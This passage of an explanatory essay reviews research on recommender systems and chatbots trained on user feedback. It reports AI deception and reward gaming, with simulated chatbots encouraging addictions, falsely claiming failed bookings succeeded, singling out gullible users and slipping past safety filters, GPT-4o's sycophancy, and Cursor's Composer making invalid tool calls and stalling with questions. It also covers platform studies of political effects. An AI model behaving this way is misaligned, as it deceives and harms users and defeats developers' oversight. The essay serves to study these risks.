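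A feed could have the same problem if its reward for each article included a prediction of whether the user would return next month. Agitating a calm person might then increase the reward immediately. This concern is realistic because Wang and colleagues include retention among the many signals that YouTube can use to approximate long-term satisfaction in a reward.

Myopic training also doesn't prevent tactics that work immediately. Clickbait gets clicks right away, and a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear may get a good rating for that answer. *MONA* states that its method cannot prevent this kind of flattery.

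Finally, a myopic system may change people without having any incentive to do so. In the news simulation, readers' interests drifted even under ordinary training, much as a user's did in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing an incentive to change people's preferences does not create an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer this because they don't want a system to stop people from changing their minds in response to good arguments. But it also means that a news feed has no incentive to change what it shows a reader who is becoming a fanatic.

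## What happens when chatbots learn from their users' feedback?

A chatbot has more ways to influence someone than a news feed does, because it writes each reply and can tailor it to the reader, while a feed chooses among articles that other people wrote.

### How conversations become training data

The simplest feedback comes from buttons, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down beside a reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists other signals a company could train on: whether the user continues the conversation, the tone of the next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. Coding tools also record whether a programmer accepts a suggestion.

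Few chatbot users press feedback buttons. Users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart to only about 0.1% of its messages. Users' follow-up messages contain much more feedback. Jin, Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT (*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, 2025). About 27% of the messages repeated an earlier request with some correction or comment, while 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

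Engineers can train on this feedback in several ways:

- They can train a reward model, a second model that predicts how likely a reply is to get a heart. They then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly.
- They can train on the rated replies directly. A method called KTO makes replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely.
- They can turn a complaint into a comparison. A model rewrites the reply to deal with the complaint, and training favours the rewrite over the original.

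All of these methods work on saved conversations. The reward model matters most for the sceptic's argument, because it can score thousands of a chatbot's replies without a user seeing any of them.

### Random wording as natural variation

A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different token early in a reply can lead to quite different advice.

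Suppose a million people tell a chatbot that they want to quit their jobs and bet on horses for a living. In 99% of cases the reply raises doubts, and 3% of those users give it a thumbs-up. In the other 1%, random sampling produces an enthusiastic reply, and 6% of those users give it a thumbs-up. The log then contains 10,000 enthusiastic replies with about 600 thumbs-up, which is easily enough to show that enthusiasm gets better ratings, even though nobody at the company chose to test it.

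*Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) calls random variation in a chatbot's wording experimentation, and compares it to randomisation in medicine. But companies would probably have chatbots draw words at random even if they never trained on the results, because it makes the writing less repetitive. A ban on deliberate experiments could easily still allow this.

Chat logs also have an advantage over the logs of a news feed. The model calculates the probability of each reply as it writes, so engineers who save that number know the propensity exactly. They can estimate how a new policy would do by weighting the old ratings:

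$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

Here *xᵢ* is the conversation so far, *yᵢ* is the reply and *rᵢ* is the user's rating. But the weights soon become uneven. If the new policy makes each of a reply's 500 tokens 1% more likely, that reply gets a weight of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. Fixed chat logs are therefore most informative about policies close to the old one, which is one reason to retrain in small steps and collect new conversations in between.

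### Four simulated settings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns when some ratings reward harmful replies, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Language models simulated all the users, writing their messages and rating the chatbot's replies.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, and another model rated its replies from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot on both with KTO and used the new version in the next round.

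| Setting | The simulated user | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as drinking or stealing | Approval | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always fails out of sight | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
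| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, except for some in the advice setting and some political flattery. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot called this a temporary loan and advised her on keeping the stock records straight.

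Williams and colleagues note that their method "solely relies on random sampling" to find higher-rated replies. They were surprised that this was enough, because the highest-rated behaviour was often the opposite of what the model had learned in safety training.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the degree to which replies encourage a harmful urge follows a bell curve, and users give better ratings to more encouraging replies. The top sixteenth of replies are then, on average, about two standard deviations more encouraging than the mean. If each round of training moved the mean to that level and left the spread unchanged, then after three rounds a typical reply would be so encouraging that the original model would have written one like it less than once in a hundred million attempts. Real training probably moves the mean less in each round. But even a very large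 log from the original model might contain no such reply, so the chatbot could learn to write one only through repeated retraining.

The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the chatbot didn't need to plan far ahead. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, the researchers saw no significant increase in harm, which they attributed to unstable training.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the settings are unrealistic. Real booking tools usually work, and people who take up smoking don't reliably rate their chatbot more highly afterwards. The experiments show what this kind of training does when ratings reward harm, but they can't measure how often real people give such ratings.

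### When only 2% of users are susceptible

It is implausible that every user in the therapy setting would reward encouragement, because many people with a drinking problem would prefer honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated users into those who rewarded harmful validation and those who didn't. The chatbot could read notes that described the first group as gullible or overdependent on it, and the second as independent.

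Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving the rest appropriate advice. This makes the problem hard to find, because a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with susceptible users, and the rest would look fine.

In follow-up tests, where half of the users were susceptible, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even without notes describing who was susceptible. It learned faster than before when the researchers replaced those descriptions with favourite colours, red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the original model more careful. When they removed the notes and left only faint hints in the users' messages, the chatbot struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but could do so in two-turn conversations. When both groups opened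 with identical messages, 75% of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

A company may let its chatbot remember past conversations for good reasons, such as avoiding repeated questions, but those memories give the chatbot similar clues. The same training that teaches it to adapt explanations to a beginner could therefore also teach it to adapt encouragement to someone who is easily led.

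### Added safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to make training on user feedback safer by adding examples of safe behaviour from two public datasets. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when the safety examples made up 75% of the data. The added examples did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a company relying on those tests could have thought the problem had gone away.

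The standard tests were poor at detecting harm. Even when every simulated user rewarded harm, training often left the scores unchanged, and when only 2% did, the scores no longer differed from the original model's.

The other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had worked. The chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The filter missed this tactic, even though the conversations it was given included the failed booking and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception.

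In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline cases that the filter let through. A filter that checks replies one at a time can therefore fail even when it classifies most of them correctly.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning didn't solve the problem either. The researchers prompted a trained model to write its reasons in a hidden scratchpad before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though training had never rewarded that reasoning. Such text may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply, so it is weak evidence of good or bad intentions.

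Similar training also produced harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. All of these models date from 2024 and are much less capable than current ones. A more capable model might be better at recognising susceptible users, but it might also start with more thorough safety training.

### Meta's test with heart reactions

Evidence from real users is milder but points the same way. Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on a million saved examples from the company's chatbot to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a larger model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. They randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

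| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 hearts per million replies to 1,280. The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. According to the paper's summary, the training maintained helpfulness and safety, but in the detailed results, helpfulness fell 16% for the version with the most hearts, and both heart-trained versions became somewhat less safe.

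That version also began to say goodbye for no reason, and did so repeatedly when a user typed gibberish. In the saved conversations, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often give one as they finish a conversation. The goodbye itself may have had little effect on whether they gave one. This resembles the confounded feeds described earlier.

The reward model's low scores for refusals are more worrying than needless goodbyes, which are annoying but do little harm. People seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request, even when the refusal is right. Han and colleagues tried to filter these cases out of the data, but had only marginal success and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

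This is a company's report on its own product, but it bears directly on the sceptic's argument. The hearts came from ordinary use, and the chatbot learned its goodbyes from a model of those users that scored its replies. The randomised test came later and only measured the result, so banning such tests would have left the habit in place and made it harder to notice.

Meta chose hearts as its signal partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. A ten-point rise in the share of messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. This is a correlation, and people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to give hearts and to stay.

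### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In a well-known case, ChatGPT became more flattering after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind it, on 24–25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on 28 April began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

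The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in more recent data. OpenAI had tested these changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

The checks before release gave mixed results. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

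OpenAI was in a position to know what it had changed, what its tests had shown and why it went ahead with the update, but its explanation of the cause is much less certain. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may have combined to produce the problem. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had likely amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. To establish the cause, OpenAI could have trained the same update without the ratings and compared the two versions, but it reported no such comparison.

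*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published earlier that week, explained more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI shapes its models. OpenAI was evidently already using the ratings in some form, so the April update may have changed how training used them.

The training needed no experiment on users because people had already supplied the ratings. The A/B test results then favoured the more flattering version, as we would expect from the earlier discussion of outer loops. Without that test, OpenAI might have given more weight to its testers' doubts, but it would also have known less about how people responded.

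OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help if people come to regret flattery, but a reward that covers a longer period also increases the reward a system can get by changing what satisfies people. The effect depends largely on whether the company measures satisfaction by asking people or by counting how often they return.

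### Where does sycophancy come from?

The GPT-4o episode suggests that user ratings cause sycophancy, but chatbots flatter people for other reasons too. Developers usually train a language model first on ordinary text, then on examples of good replies, and finally on people's preferences between replies. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues that sycophancy arises mainly in the first two stages. It also objects that blaming preferences shifts responsibility from developers, who tend to gain from the extra engagement, to users, who bear most of the risk.

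By contrast, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that sycophancy often increases after training on preferences. Whether models are sycophantic before that training is also disputed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues that found sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, and a later test that did not find it in OpenAI's models of that kind.

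Both explanations could be partly right, since training on preferences can amplify a habit that is already there. A common training method rewards good ratings but penalises the model for moving away from its earlier version. Fully optimised, it changes the odds of an agreeable reply as follows:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Δ is the extra reward for agreeing, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time (odds of 0.25). If Δ is 0.1 and β is 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, and the chatbot then agrees about 65% of the time. A slight preference among users can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. If the chatbot had never agreed with mistakes, its odds of agreeing would have stayed at zero.

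Removing user ratings would probably reduce sycophancy in some systems without eliminating it. Similarly, the models in the Zurich experiment on Reddit were persuasive without having trained on the forum.

Measurements suggest that sycophancy is widespread. *Locating Sycophancy* reports a comparison in which 11 models protected users' self-image more often than people did, by 45 percentage points on average. When the researchers presented a moral conflict from either side, the models told whichever side was asking that they were right in 48% of cases. The paper also cites Kim and Khashabi (2025), who found that models give way more easily when an objection comes as the user's next message, as it normally would in a conversation, than when they see both arguments at once. These results cover particular sets of models, and a new model could do better or worse.

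Being agreeable isn't always harmful. Someone who is grieving may want comfort, and an assistant that disputed every remark would be unpleasant and not much use. *Position* (2026) argues that agreement becomes dangerous when emotional support turns into endorsement of a belief. It describes reports in which users were frightened or unsure about what they were experiencing, and the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation without suggesting ordinary explanations. Those reports can't show how much of the behaviour came from user ratings, because the models had also gone through the other stages of training.

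### Learning from old conversations

More detailed feedback might avoid some of these problems, because engineers can learn much more from a written correction than from a heart. Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages from WildChat conversations, had a Llama model write new replies, and used the users' next messages to improve those replies. They also summarised each user's history in a short profile, so that the model could learn that one person likes statistics and another wants a quick answer.

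One version of the method beat all the alternatives the researchers tried on a standard test of following instructions. Another raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, though for those tests simulated users pointed out the mistakes. The researchers had to filter the data for quality because people's comments are often unhelpful.

The choice of signal seems to matter a great deal. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, the profiles indicated that 84.5% preferred a serious, formal tone and 4.9% a casual, friendly one. Meta's chatbot, however, used more exclamation marks after training on heart reactions. The two groups of users differ, and a language model wrote the profiles, but a company that counted only hearts could easily conclude that all users want a cheerful chatbot.

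The profiles could also help a model harm users. A note that someone likes evidence helps the model serve them, but a note that they rely heavily on the chatbot's approval is similar to the information the simulated therapist used to pick out susceptible users. The learning method doesn't distinguish helpful uses of a profile from harmful ones unless the reward does.

### Training while people work

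Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trains some of its models on people's responses within hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how this works for Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

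$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so the model gains by showing it only when *p* is above 25%. The model behaves partly at random, and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. Cursor then releases the new version and collects fresh responses, a cycle that took one and a half to two hours.

Cursor reports that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all the suggestions that disappeared were unwanted. Learning from users seems to have made the product better for them.

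In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain called this approach unusual. They said that most other providers, with whom they were competing, trained on fixed datasets or used paid labellers, and released a new model every few months. OpenAI had by then said that it also trained on users' ratings, though between releases rather than continuously.

In March 2026, Cursor reported using a similar method for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In Cursor's A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

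Cursor also reports two unwanted habits that Composer learned from live use. One involved the calls it makes to tools, for instance to open a file. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so a failed task with an invalid call never earned a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. The problem was a form of selection bias, since filtering the data had removed the evidence against a bad action.

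Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it lost reward for bad edits but not for edits it never made. This habit was harder to spot than the first, since a question is often the right response to an unclear request and no single one would have looked wrong. Cursor changed the reward after its monitoring picked up a steep fall in the share of replies containing edits.

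Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes such tricks more likely but also harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done won't put up with them. They also think training on older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. If so, a company that responded to a ban on live experiments by training longer on old logs could end up with a chatbot that has more of these habits.

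Their argument about users is strongest for work like programming, where a broken command or a missing edit is easy to see. It is weaker for the simulated customers in the booking experiments, who gave good ratings because they didn't know their bookings had failed. It is weaker still for someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit a job or stop a treatment, since they may rate the answer within seconds and not find out for months whether it was good.

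## What do studies of real platforms show?

Most of the steering described so far took place in simulations, where researchers decided in advance how people would change. Studies of Facebook, YouTube and X (called Twitter until July 2023) can test whether real people change too. They show that a feed strongly affects what people see and has some effect on how long they stay. Effects on political attitudes have usually been too small to detect within a few months, though two experiments on X found some. None of these studies shows that a recommender learned to change its users.

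### What logs can establish

Logs record what people clicked, but not what they would have done without the recommendation. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon, notices a hat among the recommendations and clicks on it. Earlier studies counted clicks like this and credited recommenders with roughly 10–30% of a site's activity. But a person buying gloves might well have searched for a hat anyway. If half of the people who clicked would have searched anyway, a recommender credited with 30% of page views caused only 15%.

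The same problem affects research on extreme videos, because people who click on them may have come looking for them. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) review studies that tracked people's browsing for months. On average, people did not watch more radical content as time went on or as a session got longer, and those who watched it on YouTube tended to read similar things elsewhere. This suggests that what people already want to watch matters a great deal. But the browsing records don't include the videos that YouTube offered and people ignored, and they can't show how someone first became interested in radical content.

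Logs are much better at showing what people see. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) analysed the feeds of all active adult Facebook users in the United States in mid-2020. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Explicitly political posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed, which limits how much political recommendations could affect most people.

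### Audits with automated accounts

In an audit, researchers run their own accounts and record what the platform shows them. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) used automated accounts that logged in to Twitter twice a day around the 2022 US midterm elections and saved the first 50 tweets from both the algorithmic and the chronological feed. Both feeds belonged to the same account, so differences between them could not come from whom the account followed. Audits like this don't experiment on users, but they can't detect persuasion because bots have no opinions to change.

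The results of YouTube audits seem to conflict. Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 automated accounts and argued that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme content, according to a review in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* by Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025). Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that YouTube's recommendations were, on average, less partisan than what people chose for themselves.

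They reached this conclusion by copying the viewing histories of 125 real people, 93 of whom came from a small group that watched mostly far-right news. For each person, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the person's real history. The others followed YouTube's recommendations: one took the top suggestion beside each video, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. The researchers scored each video by the politics of its channel and calculated

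$$\text{preference}=\text{partisanship of the person's videos}-\text{partisanship of the recommended videos}.$$

The difference was positive for all three rules. It was small for people who watched centrist news and grew with the amount of far-right video in someone's history. Under the top-suggestion rule, each far-right video among the first 60 added about 0.003 to the difference. Twenty more would therefore widen it by 0.06, or three-quarters of the standard deviation of all the videos' scores.

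In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the accounts had watched 30 to 40 moderate videos, although a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. This is evidence against a feedback loop that keeps people watching what they used to watch. But the accounts watched moderate videos whatever YouTube recommended, and a real person might have clicked on the remaining far-right videos.

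The two audits can both be right. YouTube may recommend extreme videos to far-right users, but these may still be milder than the ones those users would pick themselves. The difference that Hosseinmardi and colleagues call preference may also include some of YouTube's influence, because a user's real history includes videos found through recommendations, and years of recommendations may have helped form their taste. The results also apply only to YouTube after 2019, when it changed its algorithm to reduce viewing of what it called borderline content. Nobody outside the company can now test the older version.

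### What people think of the tweets they get

Researchers can also audit real people's feeds and ask them about the results. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Each person then answered questions about all the tweets, which were shown in random order.

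The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers felt angrier after reading the algorithm's choices (0.27) and worse about their political opponents (0.17). They were slightly more likely to want tweets like the algorithm's overall (0.06), but less likely to want political tweets like the ones it chose (0.18).

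Twitter's own randomised tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed. A reward based on engagement would therefore favour this feed, although people said they wanted its political tweets less. This is good evidence that the angry feed described earlier is realistic in one respect, since angry posts seem to do well under engagement ranking. It doesn't show that the anger lasts, because Milli and colleagues measured each person's reaction immediately after each tweet, and they say the changes in how people felt about the other side may not persist.

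### The 2020 election experiments

Meta and outside academics ran the largest experiments on people's feeds, on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In one, Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed for three months and left the others with the usual algorithm. The sample included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, all of whom had consented (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

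People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of uncivil content in their feeds fell by almost half, while the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). The chronological feed had no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

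Nyhan and colleagues ran another of these experiments, on 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, Facebook ranked posts from the treatment group's like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in their feeds. These sources' share of the content people saw fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The treatment group also saw less content with uncivil language and less from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. But there was no detectable change in any of eight measures of their attitudes, which included dislike of the other party, how extreme their views were, and belief in false claims.

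Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction. An effect of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a large effect over three months, but a smaller one remains possible.

People in the treatment group also engaged with a higher proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw, perhaps because only the most appealing ones were left. A recommender retrained on these responses might learn to predict more engagement with such posts and undo the change by showing more of them.

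A third experiment removed reshared posts, which cut the political news in people's feeds. It again had no detectable effect on polarisation, though there was some evidence that people knew less about the news. Iyer quotes Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, as saying that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence. Wagner also called the studies rigorous, and Meta could not block their publication.

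### An imitation of YouTube

Liu and colleagues built their own video site so that they didn't need a platform's cooperation. They filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage and based its suggestions on YouTube's. In three experiments, people watched up to five videos and chose each one after the first from four suggestions. Some people got two suggestions that agreed with the video they had just watched and two that disagreed, while others got three that agreed and one that disagreed.

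The slanted suggestions affected what people watched. They raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. But people's opinions on the issue hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest significant effect was 0.05, among moderates who had started with a conservative video in one of the three experiments. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. In a fourth experiment, people were shown fixed sequences of videos. Some sequences grew steadily more extreme, but this had no detectable effect either. The four experiments had 8,883 participants in total.

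In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video stayed on the site 7.3 minutes longer when the suggestions were slanted, a large increase given that the average visit was 23 minutes. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner when the suggestions were slanted. A system rewarded for viewing time would therefore be rewarded for slanting its suggestions to the first group, even though the slant hardly changed that group's opinions.

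These experiments tested a single short visit to a site that didn't learn about its visitors. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or on a small group of susceptible people. But the results make it hard to believe that a few slanted recommendations radicalise ordinary viewers.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a feed can change political opinions. In 2023, X let people choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers, who worked independently of X, randomly assigned 4,965 consenting users in the United States to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. This let them test the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological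 feed, and of switching it off among the other 3,759.

| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
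| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of switching it off are. Switching it on moved an index of all the questions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Party loyalty and dislike of the other party did not change in either experiment. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identity may take much longer to shift than opinions about current issues.

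Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people followed explain much of the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow them. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts it introduced. This looks like an auto-induced distributional shift, because the feed's output changed which accounts later feeds drew from.

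It would also help explain the null result on Facebook, where the experiment only switched the algorithm off, for people who had probably used it for years. Switching it off wouldn't undo its earlier effects. But people who had chosen X's chronological feed may differ from those who hadn't, for instance by wanting more control over what they see. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, and the difference remained, but they couldn't adjust for personality. The effects also seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

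The Facebook and X results conflict less than they first appear to. Neither showed a change in dislike of the other party, and the shift in opinions on X was about as large as the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out on their own measures.

The order of a feed can influence people's dislike of the other party, at least when researchers design that order for the purpose. In an experiment published in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down people's feeds on X. Gauthier and colleagues report that this affected dislike of the other party.

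### What short experiments can miss

A slow change could go undetected in all of these experiments. Suppose a feed moves people's attitudes by 0.02 standard deviations a month. After three months the total is 0.06, half the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out. If the effect kept adding up for five years, it would reach 1.2 standard deviations, a very large change. It might instead fade or level off after a few months, and a three-month experiment can't show which would happen.

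Small effects also require a lot of people. As a rough rule, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups, researchers need this many people in each:

$$n\approx\frac{16}{d^2}.$$

A study needs about 1,100 people per group to detect an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, but 160,000 to detect an effect of 0.01. An average effect of 0.01 could still matter, because it could come from a feed that moves 2% of its users by half a standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest. The simulated chatbots described earlier similarly learned to target the few users who rewarded harm. A large platform can easily put 160,000 people in each group, but outside researchers usually can't. Liu and colleagues had trouble recruiting even a few thousand people for their long sessions.

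An experiment on individuals also leaves the rest of the platform unchanged. People with a chronological feed still see posts by friends whose own feeds are algorithmic. If writers have learned that angry posts spread, both groups see angrier posts, so comparing the groups won't reveal this effect.

### Amplification is not evidence of a plan

Even clear evidence that a feed amplifies angry or partisan posts doesn't show that it learned to change its users. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replies and retweets. If people reply more to angry tweets, this algorithm would promote those tweets even if no tweet ever changed a reader's mood or opinions. It would therefore not be exploiting user tampering by the test Kasirzadeh and Evans proposed.

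Gauthier and colleagues found both amplification and a change in opinions, but the change could be a by-product. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so X may simply have promoted popular posts, some of which were persuasive. The preferences of the platform's owner may also have contributed.

The evidence of learned steering would be stronger if a feed repeatedly showed posts that drew fewer clicks now than other posts would have, but led to more clicks later. For example, it might show calm users outraged posts, which they seldom click on. An outside auditor could look for this pattern but would struggle to recognise it without the platform's own predictions of who will click.

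### How could a platform check for harm?

Suppose a company releases a new feed on its platform a month before an election, and the share of users who say their feed makes them angry rises from 20% to 30%. Without a comparison group, the company can't tell whether the new feed or the election caused the increase. If it had kept a random 1% of users on the old feed and the share among them had risen to 28%, it could attribute about 2 points to the new feed, but a ban on experiments would rule out this comparison.

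When editors and software updates vary a feed, the resulting logs are usually more useful to learning algorithms than to auditors. A system can learn from the logs which tactics raise clicks, because they record every user's clicks. Auditors need data on what happened to people's moods, beliefs or sleep, which the logs usually don't record. This weakens a possible defense of the ban, that if a feed varies enough for a system to discover a harmful tactic, the same logs should contain evidence of the harm.

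Keeping a group on an older version is probably the best way for a platform to detect slow changes, since the comparison can run for a year or more with very large numbers of people. But the older version may itself be harmful, and if both versions steer people equally, the groups won't differ. The platform also has to measure something other than engagement, or the comparison may just favour the version that steers people more effectively.

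Small trials with consent are easier to defend ethically and can measure harm directly. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), volunteers installed a browser extension that either left their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds unchanged or applied one of five alternative rankings. The researchers specified ten main outcomes in advance, including mental health, empathy between political groups and support for partisan violence, as well as engagement. Extensions like this don't need the platform's permission, but they miss what people see in phone apps. Volunteers may also differ from other users, and the people most at risk may be the least likely to sign up.

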